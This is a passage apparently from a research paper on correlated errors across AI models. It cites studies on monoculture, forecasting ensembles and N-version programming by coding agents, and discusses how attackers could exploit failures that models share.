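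Some of this correlation may just reflect how hard the questions are. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that if hard questions cause most errors, models will often be wrong together without depending on one another. When they allowed for difficulty, the measured correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, and when all the models are similar, a weakness they share looks like a hard question. Correlation among OpenAI's models did not show up when Jo and colleagues analyzed those models alone, but it did once they added models from other companies. Comparing the same pool on the same requests before and after distillation removes much of this problem, but comparing different pools does not.

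Another way to describe correlated errors is to ask how many independent models a pool is worth. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimated an average error correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model on forecasting questions. For ten runs, this gives

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

independent forecasters. Like SAR, this shows how little variety a large pool may contain, but it describes average errors on a fixed set of questions and not the worst inputs that an attacker could find.

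Ensemble members whose errors are correlated can still be useful when nobody chooses the inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write 48 versions of a program from one specification and ran them on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. A majority vote among three versions still cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. An attacker who knew the programs would choose the inputs on which they fail together.

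Variety also helps less if the attacker needs to compromise only one model. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose, partly because an applicant can still concentrate on gaming one firm's hiring algorithm when every firm uses a different one. Similarly, an attacker who needs only one model can look for the weakest in the pool, and a larger and more varied pool may offer more chances. SAR is relevant to an attacker who needs many of the models to fail. Hedden and Raghavan also suggest averaging the different algorithms' scores in one ensemble, so that an applicant gains less by gaming any one of them, though they doubt this is feasible in practice.
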